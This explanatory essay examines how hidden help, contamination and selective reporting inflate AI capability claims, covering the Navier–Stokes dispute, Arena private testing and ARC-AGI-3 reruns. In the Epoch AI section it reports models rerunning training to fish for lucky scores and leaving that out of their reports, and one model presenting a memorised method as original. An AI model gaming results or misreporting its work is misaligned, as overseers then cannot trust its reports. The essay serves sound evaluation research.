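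OpenAI also gave its agents easier problems, and about 100 agents found a blowup for the Euler equations with no force in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on to others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

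In a press briefing covered by Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck said that OpenAI had solved the Euler problem by a totally different method from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. The Navier–Stokes proof, however, followed a method similar to theirs. Bubeck denied that OpenAI had used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models.

In its announcement, OpenAI said it could not rule out, though it thought it unlikely, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI told The New York Times the next day that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the preceding two months could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training. Both statements can be true if only older data went into training. The two months would reach back to early July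 and so cover the breakthrough of August 15. They would not cover the earlier work, but Buckmaster describes progress in that period as slow, and much of the work was studying and improving results that were already public.

Much of the disagreement is therefore narrower than it appeared in the headlines. Both sides accept that a rumor about Buckmaster and Alpöge prompted OpenAI's effort. The rumor was wrong, since the pair had not solved a Millennium problem, but it was still a hint that such problems might now be solvable. Both sides also accept that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach was public, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. It is still unclear whether any of Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished ideas reached the model.

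### What could settle whether the method was passed on

The similarity of the methods is weak evidence of a leak, because both teams could have read the same papers. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that private work leaked. If the agents would have used this method 90 percent of the time with a leak and 60 percent of the time without one, learning that they used it raises the probability of a leak to only about 14 percent.

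Shared details that the mathematics doesn't require would be much stronger evidence. Two proofs might contain the same unusual constants, unnecessary step or early-draft mistake. If such a match would occur half the time with a leak and 1 percent of the time without one, the same investigator's suspicion would rise from 10 to about 85 percent. These percentages are only illustrative, but a match could be informative enough that the investigator should compare the pair's private drafts with the agents' early attempts, and not only the finished papers. Mathematicians with no stake in the dispute would have to judge which choices were arbitrary.

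OpenAI has the most direct evidence in its records of the 2.7 million messages its agents exchanged about Navier–Stokes. An investigator could find the first message that contains each key step and trace it backward. If an agent opened one of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, tried to make the force smooth, failed several times and then succeeded, the transcript would be good evidence that it worked the step out. If the step appeared suddenly and complete, the investigator would have more reason to look at the training data. That would not prove a leak, since a strong model may write down less of its reasoning.

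A dated log of human input should accompany the transcripts. It should record every prompt, every decision to move agents and every summary passed between groups, along with who was responsible and what they had heard about the rival work by then. A researcher who had heard the word "forced" could steer agents toward that approach without seeing a draft. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts, which would help, but prompts alone don't record why someone encouraged one group over another.

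The training records could answer the remaining question. With Buckmaster and Alpöge's permission, an investigator could search the new model's training data for distinctive passages from their drafts, even if OpenAI had removed their names. Such searches miss paraphrases, so the result would be more convincing if OpenAI also documented when it last added user data and which accounts it excluded.

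OpenAI could also repeat the work with a model whose training data ends before August 15, using the same prompts and a copy of the internet from the same date. If that model found a similar proof, the unpublished work was evidently not necessary. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the older model might be weaker or unlucky. Repeating the work is also expensive. According to Live Science, OpenAI told reporters that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

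Versions C and D of the problem are solved, regardless of who had the idea. The public record supports a capability claim something like "about 10,000 agents completed a published line of attack on a famous problem, with a research team directing them, a stored copy of the internet and several million dollars of computing." That is an extraordinary ability, but a claim that the agents did it from the problem statement alone would leave out help that OpenAI itself describes.

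Later results make it less plausible that AI's success on such problems depended on one leak. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that in November Buckmaster and Alpöge, with heavy use of AI, proved blowup for Navier–Stokes with no outside force. They took a different route, building an approximate solution numerically and then proving that an exact one lies close to it. This is evidence of what mathematicians and models can do together, but it can't show where OpenAI's agents got their ideas in September.

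### Reinventing a known method

The Navier–Stokes dispute is hard to settle partly because nobody ran a comparison in advance. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, ran such a comparison on a smaller problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published.

The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to each find a technique of their own that beat a strong existing baseline, and compared their improvement with SDPO's. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and neither had seen the SDPO paper.

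Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol knew about. Fable 5's technique produced no real improvement.

Both models' reports presented the methods as more original than they were. Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints," but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all.

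Newer models came out while Epoch was finishing the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its report didn't mention SDPO or any other earlier work, although the model had searched the starting code for "SDPO". A reader with only the report and the score might have credited Astra with inventing the method. Owen and Bye attribute most of the score to memorization, which fits the transcript well.

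However, knowing the method did not guarantee success. Claude Fable 5.1 also started to implement SDPO, but gave up after several disappointing experiments. When Epoch gave the original Fable 5 the text of the paper, it still fell short of the published result. Part of the models' difficulty was evidently in carrying out the idea, as it was for Qwen3.6-Plus, which could not complete its task even with the private document.

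Comparing the two Fable 5 conditions is a better way to measure what prior knowledge contributes, because the model is the same in both. Astra differs from Sol in general ability as well as in what it had read, so the gap between their scores reflects both. Epoch's results also concern a single technique, and a model might do better or worse at inventing another. Still, other evaluators can copy the design by taking a discovery with a known publication date, giving the same problem to models from before and after that date, and then giving the paper to one of the earlier models.

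When a discovery is credited to a model, the equivalent check is whether a model with an earlier training cutoff can also make it. If only models trained after a certain paper was published succeed, someone should check whether that paper contains the solution or a hint toward it.

### Sealed problems

Evaluators can avoid depending on cutoffs by using problems whose solutions haven't been published. Eleven mathematicians did this in February 2026 in an exercise called First Proof. Harvey (2026) describes in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* how they took ten research-level questions from their own work, kept the solutions private and gave AI developers a week to solve them. OpenAI notes in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least a couple of the questions had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them.

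OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems. OpenAI first thought that six of the model's proofs were probably right, but lowered the count to five after outside mathematicians found a fault in one. Google DeepMind reported that its agent Aletheia had solved six, according to a majority of the experts it consulted. Ten problems give only a rough estimate of a success rate. Even if they are a fair sample of such problems, five successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent.

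People were still involved in the process even though the answers were sealed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that staff had given the model no mathematical ideas. But they had asked it to expand some proofs after experts commented on them, carried messages between it and ChatGPT, and in some cases chosen the best of a few attempts. A request to expand one step can hint that the step is doubtful, even if the request contains no mathematics. OpenAI's result of five is fair for a model with expert readers, but probably somewhat higher than the same model would have achieved alone.

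The solutions were also not perfectly sealed. The organizers later found that a sketch of the solution to one problem had been archived on the website of Martin Hairer, one of the eleven, and that a proof very similar to another solution already existed. Leading specialists missed this material when writing about their own research, so other evaluators should expect to miss such things too. Evaluators need to search the literature even for a problem that its author believes is new.

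*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* applies the idea to questions that have no single correct answer. Agents received the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The graders knew the subject better than an ordinary reviewer would, but they may have favored their own approach. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers plan to repeat such trials regularly. This matters because two papers are a very small sample and models change quickly.

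Even a perfectly sealed problem gives the system some help, because its author has already solved it and so has chosen a question that is precise, worth asking and within reach of known methods. A mathematician starting a project does not have that assurance, and may spend a year on a statement that turns out to be false. Sealed problems can therefore show that a system solves new problems that somebody else has selected. To test whether the system can find good problems itself, an evaluator would have to let it choose the question, and record the choice before anyone knew whether the question had an answer.

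## How many attempts were made, and which were shown

A developer can mislead people by making many attempts and showing only the one that worked, even if it keeps every answer sealed and publishes every prompt. The company behind the leap-day film did this with its twenty runs.

### Ways of counting

Suppose a system answers a certain yes-or-no question correctly 60 percent of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. An evaluator could truthfully report any of these figures:

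| Measure | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | A single attempt is right | 60% |
| pass@5 | At least one of five attempts is right | 99% |
| Majority vote of five | The most common answer is right | 68% |
| All five | Every one of five attempts is right | 8% |

In *best-of-n*, a person or program picks one of *n* attempts to submit, so the result depends on how good the picker is. Best-of-5 equals pass@5, or 99 percent, if the picker always recognizes a right answer, but drops to 60 percent if the picker chooses at random.

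Majority voting needs no answer key, but it helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If a system gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 45 percent of the time, more votes make it more likely to submit the wrong one. Success on all *k* attempts is the right measure for someone who needs reliability, such as an accountant whose agent must process invoices correctly every day.

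Two systems with the same average pass@1 can score very differently when each task is attempted five times. A system that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50 percent whether the tester requires one success in five attempts or five successes. A system with an even chance of solving any task on each attempt scores 97 percent on pass@5, which requires only one success, and 3 percent when all five attempts must succeed.

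To estimate pass@k, a tester could run many separate batches of *k* attempts. It is cheaper to run *n* attempts once, count the *c* successes, and calculate what share of all possible batches of *k* would include at least one success. If C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, the estimate is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

With ten attempts, two successes and *k* = 5, 56 of the 252 possible batches of five contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 78 percent. A simpler calculation uses the observed success rate of 20 percent and gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. This shortcut is too low on average, because bad luck in the sample lowers its result more than equally good luck raises it.

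The batch formula does not have this bias, but ten attempts at one task are too few for a precise estimate. Two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 3 to 56 percent, and therefore with a pass@5 of about 12 to 98 percent. Testers usually get more precise figures by averaging over many tasks.

### Choosing with a checker or with the answer key

A system that succeeds on 5 percent of attempts has about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 (1 − 0.95²⁰). Whether it is fair to advertise the 64 percent depends on how someone identifies the successful attempt.

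For a mathematical proof written in Lean, the user can identify a correct attempt in the same way as the developer. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a checker that confirms a submission proves exactly the intended statement, rejects any extra assumptions and rechecks every step in a separate environment that the AI system cannot alter. With this checker, a user can run the system 20 times and keep whatever the checker accepts. The 64 percent then measures a real ability of the system and checker together, and the developer should report that it takes up to 20 attempts and what they cost.

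Suppose the task is to fix a bug, and the developer picks the best of 20 fixes by running a benchmark's hidden tests. A customer with a new bug has no hidden tests, but may have ordinary tests that accept every correct fix and one in ten wrong fixes. If the system submits the first fix that passes those tests, it will deliver a correct fix about 33 percent of the time and a wrong one about 63 percent of the time.

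A demonstration can select among attempts using a checker that users will also have, but it should report the resources this takes. Selecting with the answer key or the final score relies on privileged knowledge of which attempt worked, which nobody has for a new task.

The number of attempts can be a poor measure of effort. In Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, a single attempt can last 72 hours and cost $300, and the agent can abandon many failed proofs in that time. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort involved about 10,000 agents that shared ideas, so it is hard to define a single attempt. In such cases, the total budget is more informative.

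### The best of 27 versions

Developers can also select among versions of a system. Suppose a developer trains 27 equally good versions of a model and tests each one once. Their scores will differ by chance, and the highest will on average be about two standard deviations above their shared true level. The expected excess is already 0.6 standard deviations for the better of two versions and 1.5 for the best of ten, but rises only to about 2.2 for the best of fifty. A standard 95 percent confidence interval around the best of 27 scores would miss the true level about half the time.

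Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate and rank the models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 unreleased models there shortly before it launched Llama 4, and that Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Companies could see how each version performed and did not have to publish the scores of those they dropped.

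To measure how much this helped, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different late versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

A margin of error of 20 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10. With that much noise, the top scorer among 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 20-point lead wins about 53 percent of votes against the lower-rated model, which is a small difference in quality but enough to pass several competitors.

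The researchers' simulations gave larger gains, but the paper is inconsistent about their size. The text reports about 50 points from testing 20 versions, while a summary box reports about 100 points from testing 10. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the variation between versions arbitrarily and that it had nothing to do with the real site. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

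Arena also objected that the two identical copies' scores did not really differ, since their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the higher score still gains from the chance variation those margins describe.

Arena's better argument is that private testing helps companies find their best model. If the 27 versions also differed in true quality, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner would score about 28 points above the average version, and about 14 of those points would reflect better quality. Votes collected after the winner is chosen can separate that real advantage from luck.

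Arena's votes are useful only if the public gets the same model that people voted on. According to an Arena statement quoted in Willison (2025), Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry was a version customized to appeal to human voters, and Meta should have made this clearer. The ordinary version later did much worse, according to The Decoder.

### How Arena changed its rules

LMSYS (2024), which then ran Arena, published rules in March 2024 that already allowed companies to test an unreleased model anonymously, receive the result privately and withdraw the model. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including scores for private versions, and to limit how many versions a company could test at once, for example to three.

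Arena did not adopt either proposal in that form. It first promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Arena (2026) dropped the threshold of ten when it updated its rules in April. It now marks any score based on votes from before a model's release as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes. It also refuses to stop a test of a public model once the test has begun, and it releases the score at the end.

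For unreleased models, however, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets companies test several versions, keep the results private, and withdraw, so readers cannot see how many versions lost. How much this matters depends on how Arena uses the new votes. Counting only those would remove the bias from choosing a lucky version, while pooling them with an equal number of earlier votes would leave half of that bias.

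### Schema's second chance

A selection rule can inflate a score even when the rule is published. In July 2026 Zeng and colleagues announced results for their Schema harness on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 4.8 played each game first. If it scored below 80 on a game, the stronger Claude Fable 5 played that game too, and the higher score counted. They applied the same rule to GPT-5.6 Sol at two levels of reasoning effort.

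Taking the higher of two scores can only raise the result. Suppose a system is equally likely to score 60 or 100 on each game, so it averages 80. Under the rule, it scores 100 on the first run in half the games. It gets a second run in the other half, and scores 100 in half of those. The reported average is 90, although the system has not improved. The rule also leaves out the moves made in the discarded run, even though the test rewards efficiency.

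Someone with a new game could not apply the rule, because a game without a human baseline has no score. They could see whether the agent had finished the game, so a harness that reran only unfinished games and counted the moves from both runs would need no hidden information.

In September Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, reported a separate score for each model, which makes it possible to check how much the rule had mattered:

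| Order of play | July: higher score after any rerun | September: first model alone | September: second model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, then Fable 5 | 98.98% | 86.1% | 99.2% |
| Sol at extra-high effort, then at maximum | 95.35% | 91.8% | 96.7% |

Treating the July result as a score for Opus 4.8 would overestimate that model by about 13 points. But the second model alone did at least as well as each pair, so the rule evidently wasn't needed to score near 99 percent on these games. The comparison is not exact, since the harness may have changed between July and September.

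### Comparing like with like

Selection matters most when one system's best run is compared with another's ordinary run. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its harness, using GPT-5.5 with a limit of 500 moves per game, averaged 41.2 percent on the public games in a single run and 60.1 percent when counting only the best of five runs on each game. A rival harness called WorldModeler scored 45.1 percent in its one published run. PRO-LONG is therefore slightly behind on single runs, but it would appear to be 15 points ahead if its best of five were compared with WorldModeler's one.

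Five runs of PRO-LONG cost less than one run of WorldModeler. A user with the same budget could therefore run PRO-LONG five times, but to get 60 percent they would need a way to tell which run was best. Fox and colleagues used the scores to do this.

Their results on NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent, need similar care. The score estimates how likely a human player who had got that far would be to win. The agent played five games in a row and kept its record of the earlier ones, so the later games did not start fresh. With GPT-5.6, the best of the five games averaged 24.5 percent over ten series, and the best of all 50 games reached 40.8 percent. The highest published score for another system was 20.6 percent, the best of five independent games by GPT-6 Astra. The 24.5 percent is closer to a fair comparison because it is also based on the best of five games, although the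 agent could learn from its earlier deaths.

A reported score can also be the best of several obtained with different settings. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 was the highest of six scores at different levels of reasoning effort, though ARC Prize published all six.

### Failures that nobody announces

Selective reporting in mathematics usually means reporting only the problems that were solved. If a company tries 300 open problems and solves three, it will probably announce only those three. Readers then can't calculate a success rate because they don't know how many problems the company tried.

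Tao described the underreporting of failures as one of the biggest statistical biases in judging AI tools. People who try a tool on an open problem and make no progress have little reason to report it, and if they do, the report is less likely to spread. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* quoted Tao's view that models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures."

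Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven started a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems that includes the failures. In January 2026 it showed a success rate of only 1 to 2 percent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Terence Tao estimated at the time that 1 to 2 percent of open Erdős problems were simple enough for AI tools to solve with minimal human help, as The Decoder reported in *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*. The solved problems tended to be easy, because an automated system can work through a long list of obscure questions that few people have tried.

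These rates are now old. By August 2026, AI systems had solved several problems that were famous in their fields, including Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which Bloom calls a "watershed moment." A correct proof is correct however many attempts came before it, so unreported failures do not make those results less impressive, but they matter to anyone estimating how likely the next attempt is to succeed.

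A few researchers have published the full list of problems they tried. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a project that ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 Erdős statements then available in a public Lean library. The agent settled nine, about 2.5 percent. Some of the nine were only parts or variants of a problem, and only four problems were unambiguously solved.

Their own benchmark consists of 68 conjectures in Lean, drawn from the problems Bloom picked as the most interesting and apparently difficult of 652 open problems. Five AI systems each made one attempt at every conjecture. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 percent, and the others solved none. Astra's attempts cost at most $20,400, or about $10,000 per solution. The 3 percent can't be compared directly with the database's 1 to 2 percent, because Bloom deliberately chose hard problems. The difference between two solutions and none is also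 too small to rank the systems reliably.

Pooling several systems has the same effect as pooling attempts. In the second round of First Proof, the organizers ran four AI systems on ten unpublished problems, and seven received at least one passing grade. Those seven could be spread among the four systems, so the result does not mean any one system can solve seven in ten.

### What outsiders can work out

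An outsider with access to the system can rerun the filmed task. If the agent fails ten reruns out of ten, its true success rate is probably below 26 percent. An agent that succeeds half the time would fail all ten only about once in a thousand sets of ten. Reruns have to use the same version and settings as the demonstration, which is not always possible. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed that a model on the Arena leaderboard was the one the company sold.

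Confidence intervals help if the developer also reports how many versions or runs it chose from. If 27 equally good versions have scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, a reader can subtract about 20 points from the best score to correct for this selection. Without the number of versions, the reader can't make that correction, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in a single score. The developer can avoid the problem by running the chosen version again several times and reporting the average of the new runs, whatever it is.

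A project's total cost, including failures, limits the number of attempts it could have made. If a project spent $30,000 and one attempt costs $300, it made at most 100 full attempts. Fox and colleagues calculate that Schema's published runs with Claude models cost $6,447, but Zeng and colleagues released logs only for the run they kept on each game, so the full cost of the July result, including the discarded runs, is unknown.

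An official record of the winning run does not show how many attempts were made either. *Tycho* (2026), which describes another harness for ARC-AGI-3, reports that the harness's developers made their official scorecards by replaying moves the agent had already recorded. The replay confirms that those moves earn that score. But the scorecard would look the same whether the agent had played once or a hundred times, so readers also need the logs.

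### Registering runs in advance

The best remedy is for the developer to register the test plan before running the test. The registration should specify the exact model and harness, the tasks, the number of attempts, the budget and the rule for choosing among results. The developer then reports every registered run, including any that crashed. A developer who plans to make five attempts and submit the majority answer should register that plan and publish the majority score, even if one of the five did better.

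Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark fixed the conjectures, the harness, the number of attempts (one) and the spending limit ($300), and it reports the result for every conjecture. Arena also limits selective reporting by refusing to stop a test of a public model, so a company cannot withdraw after disappointing early results.

Registration does not prevent rehearsals. A developer could run a system privately on public tasks a hundred times, find a version that does well, and only then register it for a single official attempt that follows every rule. The official score will probably fall if the good rehearsal was luck, but it will stay high if the developer tuned the system to those tasks. To guard against this, an outside evaluator should choose new tasks after the registration and run the system on them.

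A single transcript doesn't show whether the developer deleted other runs. Rerunning the system can show how often it succeeds, but not how many times its developer tried. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private versions only because those versions answered prompts from the public on a website. When a company tests its own model on its own computers, only the company's logs record how many runs it made.

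## What reports disclose and how disclosure is checked

Outsiders rely mostly on a company's own reports to learn about hidden help in its tests. Suppose the company behind the leap-day film now publishes a proper test score. To judge it, a reader needs to know what the company did to rule out exposure, which harness and prompts it used, and what people contributed, including any rewriting of the bug reports. The reader also needs the number of attempts, the rule for choosing among them, the computing budget and some access to the transcripts. Finally, the reader needs to know who could see the test beforehand, because a company that holds the answers can tune its system to them without training on them.

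### Three reporting formats

Angulo and colleagues propose a short form to accompany each published score. The first field gives results for separate groups of tasks, or *strata*, because an average can hide failure on a group such as rare diseases. The second gives the elicitation budget: the harness and its version, the spending limit, the number of attempts and how the reporter chose among them. The third has one entry for each of the five contamination types. The fourth, *regeneration*, covers whether anyone else could produce new questions of the same kind.

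Each contamination entry is "controlled," "not controlled," "unknown" or "not applicable." Reporters who enter "unknown" should add a reason: nobody in their position could find out, they could have checked but didn't, or they know but are keeping it confidential. A company that rents its model from another developer often has to enter "unknown" for exposure during training. But it has its own test transcripts, so "unknown" for answers obtained during the test usually means nobody checked them.

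*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist of 28 criteria for a narrower purpose, assessing how AI developers report chemical and biological tests. These tests appear in *model reports*, also called system cards or model cards, which describe a developer's safety testing of a new model. The checklist covers grading, elicitation and comparison with human experts in more detail than the four-field form. It also covers which results would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer settled this before running the test. It measures only the quality of the reporting, so a clear report on a badly designed test can get full marks.

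*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) uses results that are already public. Its software gathers scores from testing tools, leaderboards and contributors, matches those for the same model and benchmark, and marks what is missing. Readers can see who reported a score, whether the settings needed to rerun the test are public, how well documented the benchmark is, and whether other reports differ.

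| | Four-field form | STREAM | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One published score | One chemical or biological test in a model report | Public results from many sources |
| Who fills it in | Whoever reports the score | The developer | Mostly software |
| Exposure to the test | Five separate entries | No criterion | One item |
| Attempts | Number, and how the reporter chose among them | Number of runs, typical result and uncertainty | Scoring rule, such as pass@1 |
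| Missing information | "Unknown," with a reason | An independent body can vouch for withheld details | Marked as a gap |

The formats are compatible, and Angulo and colleagues let a reporter fill in the first two fields by citing one of the other records. But neither the four-field form nor STREAM has a separate entry for hints people gave during a run, or for who paid for the test and could see the answers.

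### A completed form

Suppose the company rents its model from a larger developer and collects 200 crashes from its customers' private programs. Its agent fixes 124 of them, or 62 percent. The first eight rows below follow the form of Angulo and colleagues, and the last four add the other information a reader needs.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Strata | Crashes the harness's engineers had studied: 45 of 50 fixed. Other crashes: 79 of 150 fixed |
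| Elicitation budget | The company's harness, version 2.3, with public code; one attempt per crash; limit of one hour and $4 |
| Direct contamination | Controlled: the programs and their fixes have never been public |
| Derivative contamination | Unknown (not assessed): customers may have copied code from public projects |
| Temporal contamination | Unknown (unverifiable): some crashes came from faults in public software packages, and outsiders can't confirm the model's knowledge cutoff |
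| Distributional contamination | Not controlled: nobody tested altered versions of the crashes |
| Acquired contamination | Unknown (not assessed): internet off, later code history deleted, transcripts reviewed, but no separate monitoring of the isolation |
| Regeneration | No published method for producing similar tasks |
| Human input | Engineers rewrote 14 unclear bug reports before the run |
| Earlier runs | Unknown: engineers tried many versions of the harness on the 50 crashes and kept no count |
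| Transcripts | Ten, chosen at random, are public; an outside auditor has all 200 |
| Access to the test | The engineers saw 50 crashes and their fixes; the model's developer received the crashes during the run and agreed not to keep them |

The most useful entry is the breakdown by whether the agent's engineers had studied the crash. The agent fixed 90 percent of the crashes they had studied and 53 percent of the others, so a customer with a new crash should expect a rate closer to 53 percent, plus or minus about 8 points. The engineers may have picked easier crashes to study, which would explain part of the gap.

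For acquired contamination, Angulo and colleagues accept "controlled" only with evidence from outside the run that the isolation held, because an agent may alter its transcripts. The entry is therefore strict, even though the company took three sensible precautions. One of the researchers' own sample records is marked "controlled" without that evidence, and their form-checking program flags it.

The form relies on honesty. Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that it makes a missing claim conspicuous but can't prevent a false one.

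### What audits of reports have found

To measure current practice, Angulo and colleagues gave 41 documents to two coders who had not helped design the form. The results cover 38 of them: 12 system cards, 19 papers introducing benchmarks and 7 third-party reports. For each document, the coders took the first capability score in the main text and recorded whether the document fully reported, merely mentioned or omitted each item on the form.

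Only 13 percent of the documents fully reported an elicitation budget, although 92 percent mentioned some part of one. Five percent fully reported controls against direct contamination, and no document covered all five types. Benchmark papers generally disclosed the most. None of the 12 system cards fully reported any item.

Angulo and colleagues chose the rule of taking the first score to measure typical practice instead of best practice. The rule can understate disclosure in system cards, which cover dozens of tests and may document a later one much better. The zero therefore describes only the first score in each card.

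The two coders often disagreed. Angulo and colleagues measured agreement with *kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight items. Kappa can be low simply because nearly every entry is the same. Two coders who each marked 90 percent of documents "absent" at random would still agree 82 percent of the time. Kappa was zero for derivative and distributional contamination, even though the coders agreed on 79 percent of documents, because they almost always recorded an absence.

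The coders disagreed about strata and acquired contamination because they interpreted the instructions differently, for example on whether acquired contamination was possible in a given test. Depending on how these disputes are resolved, the share of documents that fully report controls on acquired contamination could be from 0 to 45 percent. The percentages are therefore too uncertain to rank developers or track small improvements. The finding that no document covers all five types is much firmer, because neither coder judged any document to fully report controls on derivative contamination.

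People who fill in the form for their own test should find it easier, since they know which harness they used. Nobody has yet tested how consistently they would fill it in.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, looked more closely at the spring 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 STREAM criteria they counted, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and specifying what results would have overturned the conclusion.

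One of their examples shows how much a test condition can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a version of a virology troubleshooting test in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's maker, SecureBio, required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent, revealing progress that the easier version had hidden. OpenAI disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterward, but a reader of the report had no way to know that the format might conceal a difference.

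Three reports from 2025 are weak evidence about today's reports, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed. Reuel and colleagues examined far more material in less depth. In about 102,000 public results, 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure were reported without at least one basic setting, such as the limit on output length. Both the developer and an outsider had published results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The outsiders reported 16.6 percent of the basic settings on average, and the developers reported none.

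By November 2026, the Evaluation Cards website, *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, reported that 78 percent of combinations were missing a setting. Reporting may have improved, but the number of combinations had also more than doubled, so the newly added sources may simply be better documented. Some missing settings are harmless because certain models don't let users change the temperature.

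Outsiders rarely repeat a test. In the original collection, 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark had scores from only one party. In about half of the 181 groups where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5 percent threshold. Many scores also come with no estimate of uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16 percent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

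### Who could see FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The people who wrote the problems had to keep them confidential, and many people assumed that no AI company could see them. On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI's research chief said o3 could solve over 25 percent of the problems, while every other available model solved less than 2 percent.

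The FrontierMath paper first acknowledged OpenAI's support that same day. In January 2025 a post on the online forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, objected that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see the problems and solutions for all but 50. That set was still unfinished, and OpenAI would receive only its problems. Epoch AI had needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement and got it shortly before the o3 announcement, but even then did not mention OpenAI's access. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but it had not done so consistently.

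In a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI called the lack of openness a mistake and said that a "verbal agreement" barred OpenAI from training on the problems. OpenAI staff denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3. The critics offered no evidence of training on the problems, but several worried that a company with the answers can score every experimental version of a model and keep the changes that help, which is harder to detect than training.

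Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, personally believed OpenAI's score but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing o3 on 50 problems OpenAI had not seen. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would still receive the problem statements. His concern is reasonable because a company with the statements could pay mathematicians to solve them. The test would also show only whether the original score was greatly inflated, because a score of 25 percent on 50 problems has a margin of error of 12 points either way.

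In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had just released, and it scored only about 10 percent. OpenAI's higher figure probably came from a version with more computing power, as BusinessGhana reports, so the gap is not evidence that o3 had seen the answers. A report should include both the computing budget and who had access to the test, because without both a reader can't tell which of them accounts for such a gap.

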